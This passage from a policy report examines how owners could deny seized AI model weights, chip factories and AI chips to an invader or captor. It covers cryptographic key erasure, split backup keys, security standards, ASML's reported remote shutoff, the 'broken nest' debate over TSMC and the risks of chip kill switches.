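*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data center into four zones, for computing, data storage, access and management. Weights are in at least two of these zones. The storage zone combines local disks with larger shared systems, and the chips in the computing zone keep a working copy in fast memory. The storage system may also share models with outside parties, so some copies may be in buildings the owner doesn't control.

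Training produces more copies. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that they don't lose the whole run to a hardware fault. If a developer saved one checkpoint a day during a 90-day run and kept them all, the site would hold 90 versions of the model. The version from day 85 might be almost as useful to a captor as the final one.

| Where the weights are | Why they are there | What would deny them to a captor |
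|---|---|---|
| Main storage | To load the model when needed | Destroying the key |
| Checkpoints | To resume training after a fault | Destroying the key, if the checkpoints are encrypted too |
| Backups | To survive a fire or a failed drive | Destroying the key, or keeping the backup out of reach |
| Serving sites | To answer users' requests | Destroying the key at each site |
| Working chips | To run or train the model | Cutting the power or wiping the memory |

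Encryption can't fully protect the copy in the chips, because a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. That copy is lost when the power goes off, but data centers have backup batteries and generators, and a captor who finds the machines running has good reason to keep them running. If the owner only destroyed the key, the captor couldn't read the copy on the disks but would still have a working model.

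### Why destroy the key instead of the data?

Cryptographic erasure was developed for more ordinary purposes than war. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) covers it as part of a program for disposing of storage equipment or reusing it safely. On a drive that encrypts its own contents, it can work like this:

1. The drive uses a secret data key to encrypt everything before storing it.
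2. A second key, called a wrapping key, encrypts the data key.
3. To erase the drive, the owner wipes the wrapping key, the data key or both.
4. The encrypted data stays where it was, but nobody can turn it back into weights.

According to NIST's July 2025 draft guidelines, wiping an encryption key typically takes a fraction of a second. A common type of key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and wiping it takes the same time however much data it protects. Overwriting a 20-terabyte drive at 200 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours. Many drives could do this at once, but a raid would be over long before any of them finished.

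If one wrapping key protects every drive at a site, destroying the key erases all the drives at once. This is convenient during a seizure, but destroying the key by accident would be very expensive.

In practice, a captor would look for a mistake, such as a forgotten copy of the key, rather than try to guess the key. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying every 256-bit key would take more than 10^51 years.

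Besides being slow, overwriting can leave data behind. A drive may have 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but let its user reach only 900, and normal overwriting can miss data in the rest. A damaged drive may not accept new data at all. Smashing drives is unreliable too. NIST's draft warns that bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can still read. The EP-3E's crew threw a computer on the floor, but its hard drive was undamaged.

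An owner with more time could destroy the key first and then start destroying the drives. NIST's draft suggests a similar order for office equipment, with a quick cryptographic erasure at the user's desk before the drive goes to a disposal facility.

The owner can't see whether erasing the key worked, because the encrypted data looks the same before and after. The owner has to trust that the manufacturer built the erase function properly and that no other copy of the key exists. Practice runs with test keys could check the erase function, but finding stray copies takes careful records.

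### Keeping the key safe until then

The key must be stored securely, usually in a small device built to protect it. The main US standard for such devices is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3. It defines four security levels and takes most of its detailed requirements from an international standard.

AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide to FIPS 140-3, explains how physical protection increases with each level. Level 1 needs only ordinary production-grade parts. Level 2 adds features that reveal tampering. A level 3 device has a hard enclosure and should zeroize, or wipe, its unprotected secrets as soon as it detects tampering at a removable cover or door. Level 4 extends detection and response to the whole enclosure.

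Level 4 is the most suitable for a seizure, because an occupier may have months to study the device. Level 1 is the least suitable, because NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026) allows zeroization at that level to be "procedural", which means relying on people to carry out the steps. They would face the same problems as the crew of the Pueblo, who had to start in time and know what to do.

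Even a high FIPS 140-3 rating doesn't guarantee that a device can withstand an army. The standard is for sensitive but unclassified information, and its examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors. NIST also warns that meeting the standard doesn't by itself make a device secure. The protections are meant to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. One of the standard's examples of data worth protecting is a million-dollar funds transfer, but frontier weights cost hundreds of times that to produce, so a state might spend far more to open a device that held the key to them.

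Once a device has wiped its key, a captor gains nothing by opening it. The owner is safest if the wipe happens before the captor reaches the device, and tamper response is better treated as a backup.

### What does destroying the key leave behind?

Another copy of the key is the thing most likely to survive erasure. An owner needs a backup because otherwise a single failed device could destroy the model. But NIST's draft warns that anyone who gets a backup key could use it to recover the data later, and advises against trusting cryptographic erasure unless the organization is confident about where and how it keeps such copies. The final guidelines clarify when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. After a seizure, the captor may also be able to force whoever holds the backup to hand it over.

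Destroying the key may leave some data readable. If a company stored weights on a drive before turning on encryption, unencrypted traces could remain. NIST advises against relying on cryptographic erasure in that case, or when nobody knows whether the drive held unencrypted data. The company should check when it installs the equipment, because nobody will be able to check during a coup.

Software encryption also needs extra care because it often stores its keys as files on the same drive as the data, where other programs can reach them. NIST's draft accepts software encryption for uses such as quickly wiping a lost phone, but generally recommends combining it with another method.

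The captor may also get research notes, software and staff who know how to build the model. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists among the assets to protect research and software that would help an adversary develop comparable models, as well as models' outputs, which somebody could use to train an imitation. Erasing the weights doesn't affect any of these. A captor with the training software and enough chips could use a few of the engineers to make a new model, much as Japan used captured oil workers at Palembang. It would have to pay for the training and wait for it to finish, so erasing the weights would still gain the owner some time.

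### What do the security standards require?

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed public account of how a company might protect weights from a state. Security specialists, advised by several AI companies, released a preliminary draft in March 2026. They want the industry to be capable of this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

The draft standard puts the weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated parts of an already isolated network. Only systems that need the weights directly, such as those that train or run the model, go inside. These systems can run only software the company has tested and signed. Weights would reach each chip encrypted. The chip would decrypt them internally and encrypt anything it sent to the rest of the computer. If this worked fully, the only unencrypted weights in the building would be inside the chips.

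Current chips do not meet this standard. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protections depend on the computer's main processor. Makers of commercial AI chips also do not design these protections to resist physical attack, which is a serious gap in a seizure because the attacker has the hardware.

Each enclave must be in one building. A company can have several enclaves but cannot link them directly by network, and it must use encrypted drives to move anything too large for the limited outgoing connection. These limits also rule out a last-minute evacuation over the network, because the owner would need as long as a thief to send the weights out. A company that follows the standard therefore needs a backup elsewhere before an emergency starts.

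The draft standard also calls for dual authorization, meaning two approved people must agree to sensitive operations. For operations on weights, at least one must be a custodian with the highest level of clearance. The company decides which operations this covers, which could include emergency erasure.

Dual authorization, which requires two people to approve an erasure, would stop one angry employee from destroying the model, but it would also let raiders block an erasure by reaching either person in time. NIST raises a similar concern about using dual authorization when an immediate response is needed to protect the public. An owner could keep the two-person rule for ordinary deletions and let tamper sensors erase local keys without approval. False triggers would then be more likely, but these do little harm if a backup exists.

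The draft requires chips inside the enclaves to be protected against tampering, and it notes that the response to tampering "may include zeroization of sensitive data". This is the closest it comes to a denial mechanism. It contains no emergency destruction plan, even in its appendix of open questions. Its scope may explain this, since this version covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves many others to existing government frameworks. But a destruction plan also needs some early preparation, because the company has to decide where the keys will be, and which of them a single command can destroy, before it builds the system.

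RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower kind of site that would run finished models but not train them. It would divide the system into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The most sensitive components would come with mathematical proofs that they behave as designed. RAND thinks companies could build such a site now with proven technology, but its fixed software and few connections would limit it to uses such as national security and emergency response.

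A site of this kind would also be easier to erase, because it would need no training checkpoints and its fixed software would leave fewer places for a forgotten copy of the weights. But if emergency services relied on it, a false trigger could cut off their access to the model during a disaster. Such a site would need a backup ready to take over.

Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, site perimeter, staff and power systems to a related project. It therefore omits most of what matters in an armed seizure, but its map of storage and computing would help an owner work out which copies to erase.

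### Should the owner keep a backup?

A backup preserves the owner's work but also gives the captor something to look for. The owner can destroy every copy, keep one in a safe place, or keep an encrypted copy and split its key among several people.

Destroying every copy of the weights is the most complete way to deny them to a captor, but a single mistake could cost the owner hundreds of millions of dollars and set it back months. If a model cost $300 million to train and the mechanism misfired once every 25 years on average, the expected loss would be $12 million a year, not counting the business lost while the company trained a replacement. Destroying every copy would also conflict with promises to keep models. Anthropic, for example, committed in 2025 to preserve the weights of models it has released. It could erase the copies at one threatened site without breaking that commitment, but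 not every copy.

Keeping a copy of the weights elsewhere makes a mistaken erasure much less harmful. The owner would lose the use of the site until somebody delivered the weights or a new key, which might take hours or days. In most of the historical cases, people delayed destroying the asset because they still needed it. An owner with a good backup can instead erase the local copy at the first serious warning and restore it if nothing happens.

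The copy also has to be recent. A company that sends out a backup once a month could lose up to a month of training if it loses the site. More frequent backups require more trips with valuable drives, though encryption reduces the risk if the key travels separately.

A backup offers no protection if the same captor can reach it, and two data centers in one city would probably fall to the same army. A site abroad avoids this but puts the weights within reach of another government, which might seize them lawfully. Encryption helps here as well, because a host government that takes the drives without the key can't use the weights.

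Splitting the key among several holders reduces the danger of trusting one person or one place with it. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about it, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Replacing the line with a curve that takes three points to determine means that any three holders can recover the key, but two cannot.

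Requiring more shares to rebuild the key makes it harder for a captor to get the key, but also makes it more likely that the owner can't rebuild it. Suppose there are five holders, each with a 10 percent chance of losing their share to the captor and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when the owner needs the key.

| Who can recover the key | Chance that the captor can | Chance that the owner can't |
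|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Only all five together | 0.001% | 41% |

With a single holder, both chances would be 10 percent. Requiring any three of five holders would make both much lower. But the calculation assumes that what happens to one holder is independent of what happens to the others. That would be false if all five worked in the same building, where an invader could capture every share at once. Holders in different countries would be safer, but they would take longer to bring their shares together.

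Splitting the key protects an idle backup but not a working site, which needs the full key to load the model. The site should have its own key, which the owner can destroy without affecting the backup.

For most owners, the best arrangement is probably to keep an encrypted copy in another country, with a split key, and to give each working site a separate key that is easy to erase. Destroying every copy makes sense only if the owner expects to lose every place it could keep one, or would rather have no model than risk its capture. A government might take that view of a model that could help design weapons, but a company is less likely to because the model is its main asset.

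### How much would seized weights be worth?

Weights lose their advantage quickly because other developers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of proprietary models. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

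Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a somewhat longer gap of about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. With that gap, the leading closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can. Mozilla promotes open software, but it also cites Epoch AI, which has no obvious stake in the result and puts the gap at four months.

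On these figures, a captor who seized the best released model would have a lead of three or four months over anyone with an internet connection. If the captor took a month to recover the weights and get them running, about a third of a 93-day lead would be gone. If the encryption held for four months, the captor could probably download something as good for free by then. Chips stay useful for frontier work for years, so a lock on chips has to hold much longer than a lock on weights.

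Some captors would gain much more than this. Raschka and Mozilla compare released models, and a developer's unreleased model could be further ahead. The SL5 draft mainly concerns companies close to automating their own AI research, whose models would be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers. A captor with enough chips could use such a model to develop the next one, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing.

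The gap also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. Mozilla notes that officials in Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. If companies stopped publishing the best open models, seized weights would keep their advantage for longer.

A captor might also want the weights for reasons other than the model's capabilities. If the owner kept serving customers with the same model, restored from a backup, the captor could study the seized copy for ways around the safeguards and use them against the owner's service. A backup saves the cost of retraining, but the owner might still have to replace the model if erasure failed.

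## Would shutdown or destruction keep Taiwan's chip factories from an invader?

An invader who captured Taiwan's most advanced chip factories probably couldn't run them for long. The factories need a steady supply of foreign parts, chemicals, software and service, and one foreign supplier can reportedly switch off its machines remotely. But the invader could take the idle machines apart to learn how they work. Destroying the factories would leave less to study, but Taiwan would lose the industry most important to its economy.

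The factories belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including processors for Nvidia. It prints the smallest parts of the chips' circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine is about the size of a bus and sells for more than €200 million.

### What is public about the shutoff?

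Nearly everything known about the remote shutoff for Taiwan's chip machines comes from one Bloomberg report of May 21, 2024. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) cites anonymous sources. In the full text, which TechCentral carried, two sources said that US officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. Two others said that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could disable the machines remotely, and that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

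According to the report, EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, and ASML can remotely force a shutoff as part of that work. The report doesn't explain what TSMC itself could do, or whether ASML could restart a machine afterwards. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

Neither company is known to have confirmed the shutoff since. The closest to a confirmation is a document that ASML circulated in Washington in 2026, after the US commerce secretary asked whether an EUV machine had reached China. Hawkins and Leonard report in *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool* that ASML counted 314 machines in operation and 26 out of service, none of them in China. ASML also wrote that it automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity".

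A connection that carries fault reports could probably carry a shutdown command too, though being able to monitor a machine doesn't prove that ASML can switch it off. The founder of a Chinese technology company told the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* that many machines have network links for updates and diagnosis, and that disabling one remotely would not be hard (Ni and Li, 2024).

Later accounts have made the claim sound firmer than it is. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, writes that the Netherlands evaluated the kill switch in its simulations, but Bloomberg reported only that the country had simulated an invasion. Evertiq's headline, *ASML: we can disable our machines remotely*, reads like a public statement by ASML, but the company never made one.

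Other headlines make a shutoff sound like destruction. The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024) and *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) both use the word "brick", which usually means to ruin a device for good, but Bloomberg described only a shutoff. A machine that ASML has switched off still has its lasers, mirrors and other parts, which Taiwan might want to use again and an invader might want to study.

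The shutoff also might not work once the invader had cut Taiwan's communications. ASML would notice the lost connection, but nothing public suggests that its machines stop by default when they lose contact. An invasion fleet is hard to hide, so ASML could send the command before troops reached the factories. But someone would have to decide to halt most of the world's advanced chip production while the invasion might still be called off.

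### Could an invader run the factories?

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in an interview broadcast on July 31, 2022, that "nobody can control TSMC by force." He said the factories depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software, according to NBC Bay Area. Liu was talking about suppliers, almost two years before anyone reported a shutoff, so his remarks are not evidence that one exists, although Bloomberg later presented them as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order.

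Liu also had a reason to make TSMC sound impossible to capture. In the same interview, he warned that an interruption would cause economic turmoil in China, "so people will think twice on this" (Taipei Times, 2022).

Others with different interests agree with him about the suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* points to three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines deposit very thin layers of material or find tiny defects. It argues that without American equipment and support, an invader could not even maintain the existing machines. Bloomberg's sources said EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

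Nobody has published how quickly the machines would fail without the manufacturer's support. TSMC does some of the routine maintenance itself under joint service contracts, so its engineers could probably keep the machines running for a while, and an occupier might force them to, as Japan forced oil workers at Palembang. An occupier could also strip some machines to repair others. If it captured 100 EUV machines and kept only 20 running, that would still be 20 more than China is known to have in production today.

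Older chipmaking machines are harder to deny to an invader. In September 2024, Dutch members of parliament Van der Burg and Kamminga (2024) asked ministers about reports that Russia was making weapons chips on old ASML machines. At least 170 spare parts for such machines had reportedly entered Russia since the start of the war in Ukraine. EUV parts are much scarcer and easier to track, but the Russian case suggests that parts can get past a ban for years.

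Withholding service also requires several governments to cooperate. The United States bars its citizens and companies from servicing some restricted equipment in China, but the Netherlands and Japan have resisted doing the same, according to Hawkins and Leonard. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would push allies to require licenses for servicing machines already delivered and to deny those licenses by default. Sjoerdsma (2026), the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that the government opposes the bill's reach into other countries. An invasion of Taiwan would probably make cooperation easier, but these governments would still have to agree on a ban and keep it in place for years.

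### What could an invader learn from idle machines?

China is already trying to copy EUV machines, using parts from older ASML equipment. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that former ASML engineers completed in a secret Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. At the time of the report, it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

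About 100 recent graduates there take apart components from EUV and older lithography machines and put them back together, which doesn't require a working machine. A camera films each desk, and workers get a bonus if they succeed.

An intact EUV machine from Taiwan would probably help this project greatly. According to Reuters, the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers have struggled to get optical systems like those of Germany's Zeiss, whose mirrors take months to make. A captured machine would come with a full set of mirrors, and a remote shutoff would leave them undamaged.

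An invader who had the mirrors would still be far from able to make them. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. Reuters' sources also said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. TSMC's engineers know how to run and partly maintain the machines, but not how to build one.

Captured EUV machines would therefore probably speed up China's program to make its own, but not complete it. They would also become less useful each year if the program succeeded anyway. If China can make its own machines by the early 2030s, keeping Taiwan's machines from it would matter much less after that.

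### What does a kill switch add?

A kill switch would mainly stop production sooner than withholding maintenance would. If an occupier could run the EUV machines for eight weeks before they failed, a shutoff on the first day would deny it eight weeks of production. The switch would add very little if the machines would fail within eight days anyway. It would also help against an occupier that had smuggled in parts or coerced engineers, as long as the occupier could not undo the shutoff.

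The table compares the switch with withheld maintenance and with physical destruction.

| Method | What stops | When | What the invader still has | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding parts and service | Machines that depend on foreign suppliers | Gradually, over an unpublished period | Some production at first, then machines to study | Yes, if the machines are still in good condition |
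| Remote shutoff | ASML's EUV machines | At once, if the command arrives | Idle EUV machines and working older ones | Not publicly known |
| Physical destruction | Whatever the owner manages to destroy | At once, if it works | Surviving parts, records and staff | No |

The reported shutoff covers only EUV machines, but TSMC also has older equipment that can still make useful chips. In 2023, for example, Huawei released a smartphone with chips made on older ASML machines and American tools. An invader could probably keep such equipment running longer than EUV machines, so a shutoff for the older equipment might make more of a difference.

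Another Chinese commentator told Ni and Li that the threat of using the switch would make ASML's customers around the world trust the company less. *Global Times* is a state newspaper with an interest in discouraging the idea, but the concern is reasonable, since a chipmaker in any country might worry that a political dispute or a mistake could stop its production.

If ASML can already stop a machine through its normal service connection, keeping that ability for an invasion is probably worthwhile. But it adds only modestly to the effect of withholding maintenance, and governments should not count on it to keep the technology from China.

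A kill switch would add much more to AI chips than to EUV machines, because an EUV machine needs constant servicing by its maker while an AI chip can run for years without any. If governments refused to service a captured data center, its chips would keep working. The Taiwanese case therefore gives little reason to think that withholding maintenance could replace a lock on AI chips.

### The "broken nest" proposal

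Some Americans have argued for threatening to destroy the factories. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in a US Army War College journal, is the best-known version of this argument. Its title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

McKinney and Harris doubted that the United States could still count on defeating an invasion. A Chinese analyst had told them that China's military aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. They proposed deterring China by making victory too damaging to be worthwhile, rather than by threatening a war between great powers.

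Under McKinney and Harris's proposal, the United States and Taiwan would plan a "targeted scorched-earth strategy", with TSMC's facilities as the main target. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so its high-tech industries would lose their most important supplier during a war. McKinney and Harris call this deterrence by punishment because it aims to damage China's economy as well as keep the factories out of its hands.

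China would have to believe the threat. The article suggests that Taiwan's leaders announce in advance that they won't let the industry fall into an adversary's hands. It also suggests an automatic mechanism, "triggered once an invasion was confirmed", but doesn't explain who would confirm it. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate skilled chip workers and give them refuge.

McKinney and Harris add other threats, including sanctions and Taiwanese missile strikes on chip factories in mainland China. They don't think any of these would be enough alone, and they want the United States to reassure China that it can live with Taiwan's present status. They cite Sweden as a precedent, which made a similar threat about its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany.

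McKinney and Harris propose planning to destroy TSMC's factories, but they present their strategy as not depending on American military force. Kumar nonetheless describes their article as a call to bomb the factories.

### Would the threat deter China?

Critics doubt that chips matter enough to China's decision. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, China wanted control of Taiwan long before it made semiconductors and would want it just as much if Taiwan were poor and agrarian. In *Broken Nest*, an Army War College podcast about the proposal, Cliff (2022) adds that unification would be almost entirely symbolic, since trade and investment already flow freely between China and Taiwan.

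Cliff also argues that the destruction of the chip factories would be a relatively minor addition to the other costs of a war for China. China exports more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan, worth almost 5 percent of its economy, and would probably lose most of that trade.

However, in June 2022 a senior Chinese government economist said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, according to TechSpot's *TSMC chairman says "nobody can control TSMC by force"* (2022). The remark doesn't establish government policy, but it shows that at least one influential person in China thought the company was worth seizing.

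McKinney and Harris accept that China might invade whatever the consequences, but reply that its leaders also care about economic growth and stability at home, and have set development goals for 2035 and 2049 that a ruinous war would prevent China from meeting. Cliff agrees that anything that makes an invasion more damaging to the invader helps deter one, though he wouldn't rely on it. The threat might therefore help discourage an invasion that China's leaders were already unsure about, but it would be unlikely to stop one they were determined to launch.

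China might also doubt that Taiwan would destroy its chip factories. The order would come only after deterrence had failed, and officials might refuse to wreck their own country's economy, as Speer did in 1945. An automatic mechanism would not depend on those officials, but a false trigger would destroy the factories even if there were no invasion.

Carrying out the threat could also weaken Taiwan's defense. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* notes that Taiwan's military needs advanced chips for its missiles, and argues that a chip embargo on China would work better. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that Taiwanese people may be less willing to fight if they think their allies plan to destroy the island to save it.

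Losing the factories would also hurt Taiwan's allies. Michele Flournoy, a former US defense official, estimated in 2023 that losing TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. Much of that loss would occur in any war that stopped the factories, even if nobody destroyed them. The extra harm from destroying them would come later, because factories that had only been shut down might restart after a Chinese defeat or a settlement, while destroyed ones would need new machines.

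### How have Taiwanese officials responded?

In October 2022 Bloomberg reported that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants in the worst case. Chen Ming-tong, head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that destruction would be unnecessary because the plants could not make chips once foreign suppliers cut them off. Taiwan News quoted him as saying that even if China owned TSMC, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg". Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the military's war games had not included evacuating TSMC engineers.

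American politicians continued to raise the idea. In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a US congressman, suggested telling China that "if you invade Taiwan, we're going to blow up TSMC". Flournoy immediately objected, citing her estimate of the economic damage. A few days later Chiu said that Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing facilities on the island, according to Taiwan News.

Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, had also supported destroying the factories. He compared it to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, after France surrendered to Germany. France had been Britain's ally until a few weeks before the attack, so the comparison probably didn't reassure people in Taiwan.

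Hioe (2023), writing from a Taiwanese perspective, argued that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war and that Taiwan's military would resist it. Hioe also expected Taiwan's opposition parties, and possibly Chinese disinformation, to use talk of such an attack against the government. Chinese officials had already begun using it in March 2023, when the foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why the United States was secretly drawing up a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan".

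Chiu's promise to protect the factories was a natural response to talk of a foreign attack. It also gives China a reason to doubt that Taiwan would destroy them itself.

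## Could an enemy or an error set off the mechanism?

An enemy or an error could set off the mechanism through the same channels that normally keep the equipment running. In 2022 attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems through the operator's own management system, and in 2024 a faulty security update crashed 8.5 million computers. This risk makes a lock on AI chips hard to justify unless the owner can quickly undo a false trigger.

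### Nvidia's objection

In 2025 China's internet regulator claimed that Nvidia's H20, a chip made for Chinese data centers, had a backdoor that could work as a remote kill switch. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, Nvidia responded that August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber wrote that the company's chips have no kill switch and should never have one.

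Reber mainly argues that a kill switch is a single point of failure. Engineers usually protect a system with several layers of security, so that no one flaw can shut it down. Anyone who gained control of a built-in switch could stop every chip that had one, which Reber calls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Owners couldn't remove the switch, because it would be part of the hardware.

The post lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the equipment that uses Nvidia's chips. A lock fitted only to data-center chips would not affect most of that equipment, but it could still affect a hospital or airline that rents computing power from a data center.

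Reber also compares kill switches to the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted its users' communications, but a key escrow system let the government decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and Reber says the backdoor's mere existence made users trust the chip less.

The comparison is partly fair. Both the Clipper chip and a licensing system depend on a small store of powerful keys, and customers have to trust whoever guards it. But a stolen Clipper key would have exposed private messages, whereas a stolen key for signing usage licenses wouldn't reveal what a chip is computing. Much of Reber's post is also about controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and a licensing system doesn't have to be secret.

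Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, since foreign customers might buy fewer chips if they thought the US government could turn them off. The company would therefore probably object even to a very secure switch, though its security argument could still be right.

The objection has also become mixed up with a different proposal, the Chip Security Act. This US bill would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay where they are allowed to be. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause it cites says only that the bill may not be read as requiring one. Either way, a location check can report a missing chip without being able to disable it.

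### Can the authorizer protect its keys?

James Petrie's embedded off-switch is a good test of Nvidia's argument. Each chip stops unless it keeps receiving signed usage licenses. Each chip has thousands of locks, so a captor has no single point to attack, but one authorizer issues all the licenses. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* considers three attacks on the authorizer and its connection to the chips, and proposes safeguards against each.

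| Attack | Effect | Proposed safeguards | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting every copy of the signing keys | The chips stop permanently | Encrypted backups in different regions, kept in secure devices | Each backup is another copy to steal |
| Stealing the keys | The thief can issue unlimited licenses | Several independent holders must cooperate; each batch of chips has its own key | The thief could coerce enough holders, or find the keys for several batches together |
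| Cutting the network | Chips stop when their licenses run out | Licenses that last for days; satellite links or hand-carried storage devices | An outage could outlast the licenses, and a captor gets more use from seized chips |

A lost or stolen key would be unusually serious under this design. A bank can normally replace a key it loses control of, but here the matching public key is wired into the chip, so not even the authorizer can change it. If the manufacturer had wired in a spare, the chips might keep working after one key was lost. A spare wouldn't help against theft, though, because the chips would still accept licenses signed with the stolen key.

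Requiring several holders to cooperate, as with a split backup key for weights, makes theft harder but loss easier. In its 2025 election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to the votes among three trustees and needed all three shares to count them. One trustee lost his share, and the association had to void the result, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association is switching to a system that needs only two of the three shares.

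The cryptographers could rerun the vote, but an authorizer that lost its only signing key the same way would disable every chip that depended on it, without any enemy involvement.

Splitting the key also protects less against an enemy who wants to stop the chips than against one who wants to use them. If five holders all have to sign a license, a thief needs all five shares, but a saboteur only has to keep one holder from signing.

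The thousands of locks on each chip have the same weakness, since a fault in only a few can spoil the chip's results. Suppose each lock has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year. A chip with 1,000 locks would have about a 0.1 percent chance of failing, and an owner with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a year. The owner could tolerate that, but not a design flaw that made every lock fail on the same day. To prevent such a flaw, Petrie proposes the testing that chipmakers already do on other parts of a chip.

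Usage licenses have one important advantage over the kind of switch Reber describes, because they have no "off" command to steal. An attacker who breaks into the licensing service can stop it from issuing licenses, but chips with several days' allowance keep running, which gives the authorizer that long to notice the attack and restore the service. This protection is weaker just before a renewal, when little allowance is left, and it disappears if the site also loses power, because the allowance then resets to zero.

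Nvidia's objection is therefore strongest against a switch triggered by a remote command and weaker against licenses that expire slowly. But even with all of Petrie's safeguards, the chips would depend on an outside service that somebody could attack, misconfigure or order to stop.

### Remote locks that worked

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership of 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. Some machines went to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the looters found they couldn't start the harvesters. Fylyppov and Lister report in the CNN story *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that somebody had locked them remotely.

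The evidence for this success is thin. The account of the lock comes from one contact in Melitopol, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. The same person said that the looters could still sell the harvesters for parts, and that they seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to get around the lock. CNN published the story too early to report whether the consultants succeeded.

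It was also an easy case. The machines were for sale and not in use, so locking one by mistake would have done the dealer little harm. The looters had evidently left the machines' communications working, because GPS tracked the equipment to a village in Chechnya. An army that seized a data center would expect a remote command and could block it.

A larger and better documented case came in February 2026 and involved Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink was never officially sold in Russia, but reports from 2024 described terminals reaching Russian troops through third countries and front men, much as smuggled AI chips reach barred users. By the end of 2025, the Russians were attaching terminals to attack drones.

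SpaceX and Ukraine responded with a list of approved terminals. Ukrainian soldiers and civilians registered theirs, and SpaceX began to deactivate all the others in Ukraine (Kolomychenko, *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, 2026). SpaceX also shut down any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometers an hour, to prevent its use on drones. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, dates the cutoff to February 5 and says it contributed to worse communications in Russian units.

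The captured and smuggled terminals stopped working by default, without anyone having to find them first. But the list protected only registered terminals from being cut off by mistake. Ukraine's own army had been using some terminals that it had activated unofficially, and these would have stopped working too if their users hadn't registered them.

Russian troops looked for ways around the list, for example by recruiting Ukrainians to activate terminals for them. They still had radios and fiber-optic cables. Kolomychenko expected slower communications and trouble with drone video, but not a collapse of command. Disabling seized AI chips might likewise only slow a captor that already had other chips.

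### When an enemy sends the command

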